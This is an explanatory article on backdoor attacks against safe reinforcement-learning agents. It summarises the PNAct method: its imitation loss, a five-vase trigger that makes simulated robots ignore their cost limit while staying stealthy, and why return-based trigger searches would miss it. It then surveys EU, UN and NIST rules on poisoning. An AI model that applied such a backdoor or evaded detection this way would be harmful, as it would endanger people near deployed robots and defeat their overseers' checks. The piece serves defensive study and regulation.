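Safe reinforcement learning builds safety limits into training. Besides the reward, the agent receives a cost whenever it does something unsafe, such as driving through a hazard. It learns to maximise its return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who controls this training can plant a backdoor that makes the agent ignore the limit.

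The attacker first trains one policy to respect the cost limit and another to pursue reward alone. The attacker then trains the final policy to imitate the unsafe one when the trigger is present and the safe one otherwise. For each state, the method takes a "positive" action a⁺ from the policy to imitate and a "negative" action a⁻ from the policy to avoid. Training reduces

λ × error(policy's action, a⁺) − (1 − λ) × error(policy's action, a⁻)

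The first term pulls the policy towards the positive action, the second pushes it away from the negative action, and λ balances the two terms. When the trigger is present, the two actions swap roles.

The researchers tested the attack on a simulated car, a simple "point" robot and a four-legged "ant". Each had to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards. The trigger was a fixed arrangement of five vases, and the cost limit was 25. The table gives average costs over 100 episodes for agents based on one safe learning algorithm, RCPO, when roughly one training episode in ten contained the trigger.

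| Agent | Clean policy, trigger present | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20.1 | 16.3 | 41.9 |
| Point | 26.3 | 22.6 | 45.9 |
| Ant | 22.0 | 19.7 | 27.8 |

The clean policies' costs suggest that the vases alone don't explain the increase for the car and the point robot. The effect on the ant was much weaker. Costs varied widely between episodes, and the point robot's clean policy slightly exceeded the limit without any attack.

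The researchers called an attack effective if the average cost with the trigger was above 25 and higher than without it. They called it stealthy if the cost without the trigger was at most 25 and the trigger didn't lower the average reward. The attack was both effective and stealthy in 40 of the 45 combinations of three safe algorithms, three robots and five trigger frequencies.

An attacked policy can stay within an average cost limit even if some test episodes contain the trigger. For the car, about a third of episodes could contain it before the average cost reached 25. The trigger also raised the car's average reward from 18.0 to 24.7, because driving through hazards is quicker. A search for triggers that lower the return, such as Plan2Cleanse in its usual form, would therefore probably miss this one. A defender could instead search for triggers that cause high costs.

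Guo and colleagues assume that the user outsources training or downloads a finished policy, and their attacker changes the training objective itself. Recording costs correctly would not stop such an attacker, but a monitor that keeps the car out of hazards after deployment could, because it doesn't depend on what the policy learned.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers poisoning of systems the Act classifies as high-risk (European Commission, *Article 15*). Technical measures must, "where appropriate", prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training dataset or pre-trained components. Developers may also use backup or fail-safe plans to make these systems robust, but the article doesn't require them for every system.

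Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention simulators or rewards. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Transitions and rewards from a simulator seem to fit this definition, but the phrase "training data set" more naturally suggests a fixed collection. Article 15 also requires systems, more broadly, to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit their weaknesses. It is less clear how this requirement applies to a supplier whose software the developer chose to install.

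These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting these duties until it changes the design significantly. A company could therefore sell a robot with an older policy for years.

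The same regulation moved machinery, including many robots, to a group of products that Article 15 doesn't cover directly, which already included cars and aircraft. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, it has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data from deliberate corruption, and to keep machines with self-evolving behaviour within a defined task and movement space. For cars, UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks from their suppliers, which could include the supplier of a simulator. Neither regulation sets specific rules for simulators or rewards.

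The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks and defences. Alina Oprea, who helped develop SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze, co-wrote it. The taxonomy distinguishes poisoning that degrades a whole model from poisoning that targets particular inputs or plants a backdoor, and it discusses defences such as cleaning the data and reconstructing triggers. It also covers attackers who control source code, including third-party libraries. A malicious simulator would fit that description, although the taxonomy has no separate category for altered transitions or false rewards.
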